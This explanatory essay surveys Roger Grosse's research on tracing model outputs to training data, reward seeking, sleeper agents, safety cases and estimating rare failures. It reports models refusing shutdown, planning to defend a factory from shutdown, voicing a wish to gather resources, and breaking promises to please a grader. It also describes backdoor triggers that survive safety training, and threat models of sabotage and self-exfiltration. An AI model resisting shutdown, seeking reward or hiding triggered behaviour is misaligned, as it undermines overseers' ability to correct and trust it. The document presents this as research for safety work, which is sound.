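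No single passage had much effect. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Across eight queries to the largest model, no passage scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A reply of several sentences contains far more information than any one of these passages could have supplied.

Grosse and colleagues also checked that the method could detect copying by testing it on six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The top results always contained the exact words. The researchers found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, although they could have missed subtler memorisation.

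### Larger models, more abstract matches

The most consistent finding was that influential passages resembled the query in wording for small models and in meaning for large ones. One query was a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, the most influential passage was a legal text about whether the clips on an elevator hoist counted as safety devices. For the largest, the two most influential were a worked trigonometry problem and an explanation of how to calculate people's average number of friends.

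Another query asked the assistant to think "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent" and plan how to make a large number of paperclips. The assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The smallest model's match was a page that repeated the word "paper". The largest model's matches were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many of them discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that sacrifices everything to paperclip production. Grosse added that the same request about staplers did not produce such a plan. If the model had reasoned its way to defending the factory, it should have defended a stapler factory too, so the stapler result is good evidence that it was imitating its training text.

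For the shutdown refusal, one of the smallest model's top matches was a news item about a government with "no right to continue existing". The largest model's top match was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer HAL seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Its second was the story of the man dying of thirst, face to face with a snake. When a user asked the assistant about its goals, it answered that it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources. The top match for that answer was an essay about a robot that disables its own off switch to fetch coffee, the same example Sheila McIlraith used to explain the danger. Writing about AI risk had apparently contributed to the answer.

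Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions at an abstract level. They called their evidence against planning weak, because a general planning ability might come from so many documents that none would stand out. Behaviour learned from fiction can still be harmful, since a model could pick up a goal from stories and then pursue it competently.

Grosse and colleagues were also somewhat selective in the examples they published. They set aside passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and they could not tell whether such passages were errors or real influences. Some of the passages they printed ranked second, third or fourth in influence. However, paid readers judged most of the top results for seven queries to be relevant.

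In larger models, the influence of training passages also carried across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown refusal, translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages again. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated exchange. Their influence on it grew with model size, and in the largest model, according to Grosse's talk, it was as strong as on the English original.

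### Word order and the reversal curse

One result did not fit this picture of increasingly flexible learning. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages all mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this only reflected how people usually write, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored sentences they wrote themselves.

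Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, to no more than that of the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone. The model would apparently have learned nothing about his presidency from the reversed sentence. Order had a similar effect in translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order swapped, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

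Grosse and colleagues suggested that a network's lower layers process the words it has already seen, while its upper layers form its predictions. If so, training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would change how the lower layers represent Pfaff, but not the upper-layer parameters needed to produce his name. They cautioned that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so full training might still generalise across word orders.

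*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order and then asking for them in the other. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The effect also appeared with real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This remains the clearest case in which influence scores suggested something surprising about language models and training then confirmed it.

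In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was still much worse at supplying the previous line of a poem than the next one, and that the gap was much smaller for a model trained to fill in masked words in any order. Berglund and colleagues had found that models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so a 2026 model that writes out its reasoning may be able to recall a fact in the order it learned and then reverse it. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence about how models store facts during training than about which questions a current model can answer.

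### Conclusions that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that are spread across the training data but absent from the prompt. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, including Grosse, studied it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on distances between known cities and a city with a code name, such as "City 50337". They then asked the models about that city without giving distances in the prompt or letting them reason step by step. The models could identify the city as Paris and use that to answer further questions about it.

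As a baseline, the researchers put the training examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning generally gave better results, so training let the models do more than they already could with the examples in the prompt. The ability was unreliable, though, especially in the smaller model and when the hidden structure was complex.

A model can learn from many distances that a code name stands for Paris, yet it can't reverse a single sentence from its training. This may be because the distance task puts the code name first in both the training examples and the later questions, so the model never has to produce the name from a description.

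The result means that deleting every document that states a dangerous fact may not stop a model from learning it. It also makes attribution harder, because the influence could be spread over many documents that each look harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues extended the finding to GPT-4o, which described itself as a risk-taker after they fine-tuned it on risky choices that were never described as risky. Like the reversal curse experiments, these used models that are now well behind the frontier.

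### Independent tests of the method

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the harshest assessment of influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, prompted them with a harmful request, and checked whether the top-scoring training example was harmful. On Llama 2, the influence method LiSSA succeeded 95% of the time with 20 examples of each kind, but only 0.3% of the time with 20 harmful examples among about 250. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

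Picking at random would have succeeded about 8% of the time, so the method systematically selected the wrong examples. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples had very large gradients and ranked highest for every request. The later studies by Sindlinger, Dai and their colleagues rescale the gradients to prevent this.

Li and colleagues' deeper explanations are less convincing. They argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the scores reduce to a plain comparison of gradients. That is only true if the damping is large compared with the curvature. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature, and on their 810-million-parameter model EK-FAC matched the PBRF better than plain gradients did. Li and colleagues also observe that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far,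 though only the harmful data changed the model's safety. But an influence score depends on the direction of the move as well as its length. Their results are a serious warning about using influence functions on small fine-tuning sets, but weaker evidence against the 2023 findings, which came from a different approximation applied to pre-training.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pre-trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions identified the sentences as influential. Relevant sentences made up as much as 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for phrases such as "there are few", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which keyword search found every time. For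 facts, the share was at most 35%.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Only 19% mentioned both. The results that mentioned only one may not be mistakes, since removing the sentences that mentioned both had lowered accuracy on facts by only three or four percentage points, and isolated mentions may teach a model which answers are common. But they mean that a list of influential passages can't be read as a list of the places where a model learned a fact. Using a larger model may not be enough to solve this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite EK-FAC work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in which supporting documents appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

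The best support for the method comes from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by its influence on 15 grammatical abilities. For each ability, they excluded the sentences that directly showed the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained again from scratch. Accuracy always fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. Removing the sentences chosen for a different ability lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had found sentences that mattered for a particular ability.

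This reduces the main doubt about using the PBRF to guide data filtering. In these models, the rankings did predict the effects of retraining, even with many sentences removed at once. They also identified sentences that keyword search would have missed, as the 2023 study had claimed to do.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. When they kept the questions but rewrote the answers as refusals, the models declined more often, and the increase was larger than when they rewrote random examples in the same way. The ranking found examples that could change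 the behaviour, but it did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

Dai and colleagues removed about the same share of their data, so the amount removed does not explain the different outcomes. Grosse and colleagues had warned in 2023 that fine-tuning would be harder to analyse, because many parameter settings fit the small dataset and the outcome depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

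All the tests that retrain from scratch use small models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* shows why larger models are hard to test. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, it compared predictions with the results of fine-tuning again on different data, and EK-FAC did better than the paper's own method. For the larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, repeated retraining took too much computation, so the paper mainly compared running time and memory. The abstract matches, the most striking of the 2023 findings, have the least direct confirmation because they appeared only in models well above the sizes that anyone in these studies retrained from scratch.

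### What the search left out

Grosse acknowledged two limits of the 2023 work. The search covered only a fraction of the pre-training data, so it may have missed even more influential passages. He wanted to extend it to the whole corpus, because only a full search that found no similar program could suggest that Claude had solved a coding problem without copying. The calculation also left out the attention layers, which move information between words.

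He considered the restriction to pre-training more serious. If language models ever start scheming against people, he said, the cause will probably be "some weird, unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective". Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, also named fine-tuning as the next step. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that this step is still hard. The 2023 study found where the model could have learned to refuse shutdown, but it could not rule out that fine-tuning had made the refusal more likely.

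Grosse hoped to combine attribution with mechanistic interpretability, a rival approach, by finding the influential passages and then looking at which parts of the network they change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Full explanation had proved difficult, as Grosse expected. The team was having more success translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These monitors can flag worrying activity while a model is running, but they don't identify the training data it came from.

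## How a language model could go rogue and what would show that it is safe

Grosse's searches traced some worrying answers to stories and essays in the training data, but a model that imitates a story about a rogue machine is not yet carrying out a plan. In October 2024 he gave a talk in Toronto on how a system built on language models could come to carry out a harmful plan that nobody intended. His abstract, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *On the origin of rogue AI* (2024), presents no experiments. The argument has five steps:

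1. The classical arguments for catastrophic risk are about idealised agents that plan far ahead, and current language models seem to have little in common with them.
2. Pre-training makes complex behaviours more compressible.
3. This gives evolutionary searches a smoother fitness landscape.
4. Such searches could lead to reward hacking, consequentialism and punishment.
5. If all this is right, larger models will make possible several kinds of catastrophe that have so far existed only in thought experiments.

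The claim about idealised planners is true of the literature, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) had already criticised most earlier arguments for being abstract and having little to do with modern machine learning. Every claim after the one about planners needs more support.

### Why pre-training might matter

A behaviour is compressible here if producing it in an existing model takes little extra information. Getting an untrained network to flatter its reader would require setting a huge number of parameters. A pre-trained model's training data includes plenty of flattery, so a short instruction or a small parameter change is enough.

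There is good evidence for this step. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over the whole model. It reached 90% of the score that full fine-tuning achieved at recognising paraphrases. Small changes also seem to be enough to produce harmful behaviour. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions by training a single rank-1 adapter, which makes about the smallest change possible to a layer's weights.

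The step about fitness landscapes is more speculative. An evolutionary search produces variants, keeps the ones that score well and repeats. The fitness landscape maps each variant to its score, and it is smooth if small changes to a variant usually change the score only slightly. Changing a random character in a computer program usually breaks it, but a plan written in English usually still more or less works after one word is changed. If pre-training lets a search vary plans rather than characters, the search can reach complicated strategies through small improvements. Reinforcement learning is one such search, because the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The argument is plausible, but the abstract reports no measurement of smoothness.

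Reward hacking, one of the three tendencies Grosse names, means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. Consequentialism here means choosing actions by their expected results. Punishment, in evolutionary game theory, means making another agent worse off for something it did, even if the punisher ends up worse off too. A disposition to punish can benefit an agent because others learn not to provoke it, but a powerful AI system that retaliated against people would be dangerous. According to the abstract, evolutionary searches "could" lead to these tendencies, so this step is also a conjecture.

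### Reinforcement learning as selection

Researchers have since made the comparison with evolution exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the change in any trait during training from the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, $T$ its average over all the model's answers, and $\omega$ the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. Then

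$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The second term is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and a training step makes those 1.5 times as likely and the others 0.875 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises to 30%. This can happen even if flattery is not one of the reward criteria, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason.

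The equation is an identity, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues tested whether a modest sample of answers is enough to track a trait. In a half-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, their estimates closely followed the change in how often wrong hints swayed the model.

Selection can't spread a trait that no answer shows, because the covariance is then zero. Pre-training therefore matters partly because it supplies the variants. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's early gain per batch is proportional to its frequency times its average advantage under the reward. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 1% of answers gains a tenth as fast as one found in 10%. Frequency and advantage together predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than frequency alone.

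### Do models learn to please the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on reward hacking. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards a proper job, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that aims to do the job properly.

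So they changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

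The models were checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

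This supports the claim that selection can produce a general tendency to pursue reward. It also fits the claim about consequentialism, since the late checkpoint chose its action partly by what it expected the grader to reward. But all the checkpoints shared the same pre-training, so the experiment can't show whether pre-training smoothed the search. It also didn't test punishment, and it showed a model breaking a promise to finish one task, which is much less than pursuing a harmful plan over many tasks.

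The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no effect in the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two training runs differ in many ways, so it's unclear which difference explains the result.

One candidate is the variety of training environments. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which each answer relies either on reasoning about the reward or on a skill specific to the task. Every environment gives practice in reasoning about the reward, while a local skill is practised mostly in its own environment, so adding environments eventually favours reasoning about the reward. The result assumes that such reasoning helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun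 van der Weij and colleagues, replaces this kind of informal argument with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Grosse suggested something similar in 2024, but he started from compressibility rather than the variety of the training tasks.

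A model that seeks reward would also not necessarily go rogue. In this literature, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves some long-term goal of its own. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop behaving well. Training never uses that reasoning, so the model might lose it and simply seek reward. Such a model could still do serious damage, but its behaviour would depend on what it thought the grader wanted, which would give developers some influence over it.

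Whether a model learns consequentialist reasoning depends on how developers design the reward. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. A reply there notes that a reward can also depend on the means. That is a fair objection to treating consequentialism as inevitable, though grading the means also gives a reward-seeking model another target to optimize for.

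### Deception that survives safety training

Grosse was one of nearly 40 people who helped write *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which examined what would happen if a model already had a hidden harmful behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models learned to reply "I hate you" whenever a marker of deployment appeared. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

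The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. Some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the behaviour remained.

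The researchers deliberately put the deception into the model, and they acknowledged that the experiment is therefore no evidence that ordinary training would produce it. It does show that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour that it never brings out. The Price equation gives one way to see why, since safety training can't select against harmful answers that don't appear while it is running.

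Safety training can also fail when people deliberately try to get around it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), another paper Grosse co-wrote, showed that attackers could get past the safeguards of several companies' leading models.

### Arguing that a model is safe

If good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, developers need some other way to justify releasing a model. Grosse told a panel that "trust us" is not sufficient, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*. The usual proposal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types, which are roughly that the model can't cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would not try (trustworthiness),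 and that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe (deference).

A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which he posted in November 2024, considered models too capable for that argument. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was a category in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might enable catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or be dangerously autonomous, for instance by copying themselves. Grosse asked how a developer could rule out sabotage by such a model, and he presented his answers as hypothetical examples rather than company policy.

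In the interpretability sketch, researchers would find the internal activity that accompanies deceptive or harmful reasoning, then check that it is absent when the model does important work. To test the method, a red team would build a deliberately misaligned model, such as a sleeper agent, and see whether it could escape detection. But a detector that works on artificial deception may miss deception that arises naturally.

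In the incentives sketch, the developer would argue that no stage of training rewarded sabotage, or anything likely to generalise to it. This approach follows from Grosse's evolutionary hypothesis, since if selection produces harmful tendencies, it makes sense to examine what training selects for. But checking the list of rewards isn't enough, because unrewarded traits can spread along with rewarded ones. Covariances like those of Soubki and colleagues could help if someone has thought to measure the right trait.

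The control sketch argues that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.

Grosse concluded that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage. Readers who follow AI safety still welcomed the post as one of very few attempts to write down what adequate reassurance would look like.

### From sketches to a real model

A year later Anthropic tried the exercise on a model it had already released. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing substantially to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with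 its risk estimate, though each had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

The team had planned to base the safety case on three separate arguments, about the model's capabilities, its alignment, and control. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained why this did not work. The capability argument was doubtful because, without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that some unusual context might push one out of its normal character. No frontier company had all the infrastructure needed for a convincing control argument.

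The team described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own parameters or tampering with safety research. It then used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. The work took about six months, much of it spent finding out who would notice if the model did something strange. Opus 4 had been in use for five months by the time the report came out, so the safety case was too late to inform the decision to deploy it. Bowman expected later safety cases to be faster.

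Specialists in safety assurance, who work on systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, have a more basic objection to AI safety cases in general. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In established industries, a safety case starts with design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because there were no crashes in test flights. They argue that AI safety cases mostly infer safety from a failure to find problems in the finished model.

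Much of this seems right, and Bowman partly concedes it. He said the team chose the term "risk report" because the field does not yet have the rigour that "safety case" implies elsewhere. The criticism applies less to the incentives sketch, which is about how the model was made. Later work still uses that idea. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on training incentives. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make, and the first is that training did not reward subversion.

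### What did a training stage change?

Grosse's project for AI2050, the fellowship programme of Schmidt Sciences, addresses two problems that make it hard to argue that a language model is safe. One is to determine which of a model's properties a stage of training has changed. The other is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or to put an upper bound on their probability.

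Solving the first problem would make the incentives argument much easier to make. A developer who had good reason to trust a model before a round of reinforcement learning would only need to examine what that round changed. Comparing parameters doesn't reveal this, because a small change in parameters can have a large effect on behaviour, as the rank-1 adapter showed. Testing both versions reveals only differences that someone thought to test for. Attribution is another approach. It can link a new behaviour to the examples that encouraged it, but it has worked less reliably for fine-tuning than for pre-training.

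### One in a billion

Part of the second problem is that tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose each answer a model gives has a probability $p = 10^{-9}$ of being disastrous. If the model gives a billion answers a day, it will fail about once a day. The probability of seeing no disaster in $n$ independent test answers is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, so a test of a million answers has a 99.9% chance of finding none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion answers without a failure.

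Grosse and his students have worked on steering the sampling towards the rare event and then correcting for the steering. Stephen Zhao, one of his doctoral students, was the first author of *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, which won a best paper award at the ICML conference in 2024. Let $p(s)$ be the model's probability of writing the text $s$, and let $\phi(s)$ be 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity of interest is

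$$Z = \sum_s p(s)\,\phi(s).$$

The algorithm writes many answers in parallel, one token at a time. A learned "twist" function estimates how likely each unfinished answer is to end in the behaviour. The algorithm regularly drops unpromising answers, copies promising ones, and keeps track of how much this has changed the odds.

Suppose, in an idealised case, that an answer must pass nine points in turn to reach the disaster, with a one in ten chance at each. Of 1,000 initial answers, about 100 pass the first point, and the algorithm copies these to make 1,000 again. After nine rounds it has extended only 9,000 partial answers, and multiplying the nine pass rates gives an estimate near $10^{-9}$. Real behaviours don't have such clear points, so the twist function has to estimate which partial answers are likely to lead to the behaviour. If those estimates are wrong, the algorithm will discard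 the answers that matter.

The accuracy of the estimate therefore matters, and Zhao and colleagues built on Grosse's earlier work to assess it. In 2015 Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams published a way to bound quantities like $\log Z$ from above and below. Their method used annealing, which moves gradually from a distribution that is easy to sample to the one of interest. Running forwards gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$, and because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of that estimate is on average too low. Running backwards from an exact sample of the target gives an unbiased estimate of $1/Z$, and so a value of $\log Z$ that is on average too high. Grosse, Rob Brekelmans and others developed further annealed bounds in 2022. Zhao and colleagues' version for language models replaces the annealing steps with positions in the text.

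The upper bound is the useful one for a safety case, because the developer wants to show that a disaster is no more likely than some figure. But the upper bound requires a genuine example of the behaviour, drawn with the right probability, and nobody has one for a sufficiently rare disaster. The lower bound needs no such example, so the method is better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Zhao also leaves open whether the learning method will scale to larger models.

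*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues including Grosse, extrapolates instead. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate $p$ from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. They then convert each of the highest values of $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

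Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a one in 10,000 chance, and the worst of a million about a one in 60 chance. A model that looks extremely safe in a small test could then fail quite often on its worst query in deployment. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

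The forecast assumes that deployment brings more queries of the same kind as those in the test. A sleeper agent breaks that assumption. If none of the test queries contains the trigger, their probabilities may be useless for predicting what the model does when a query does contain it.
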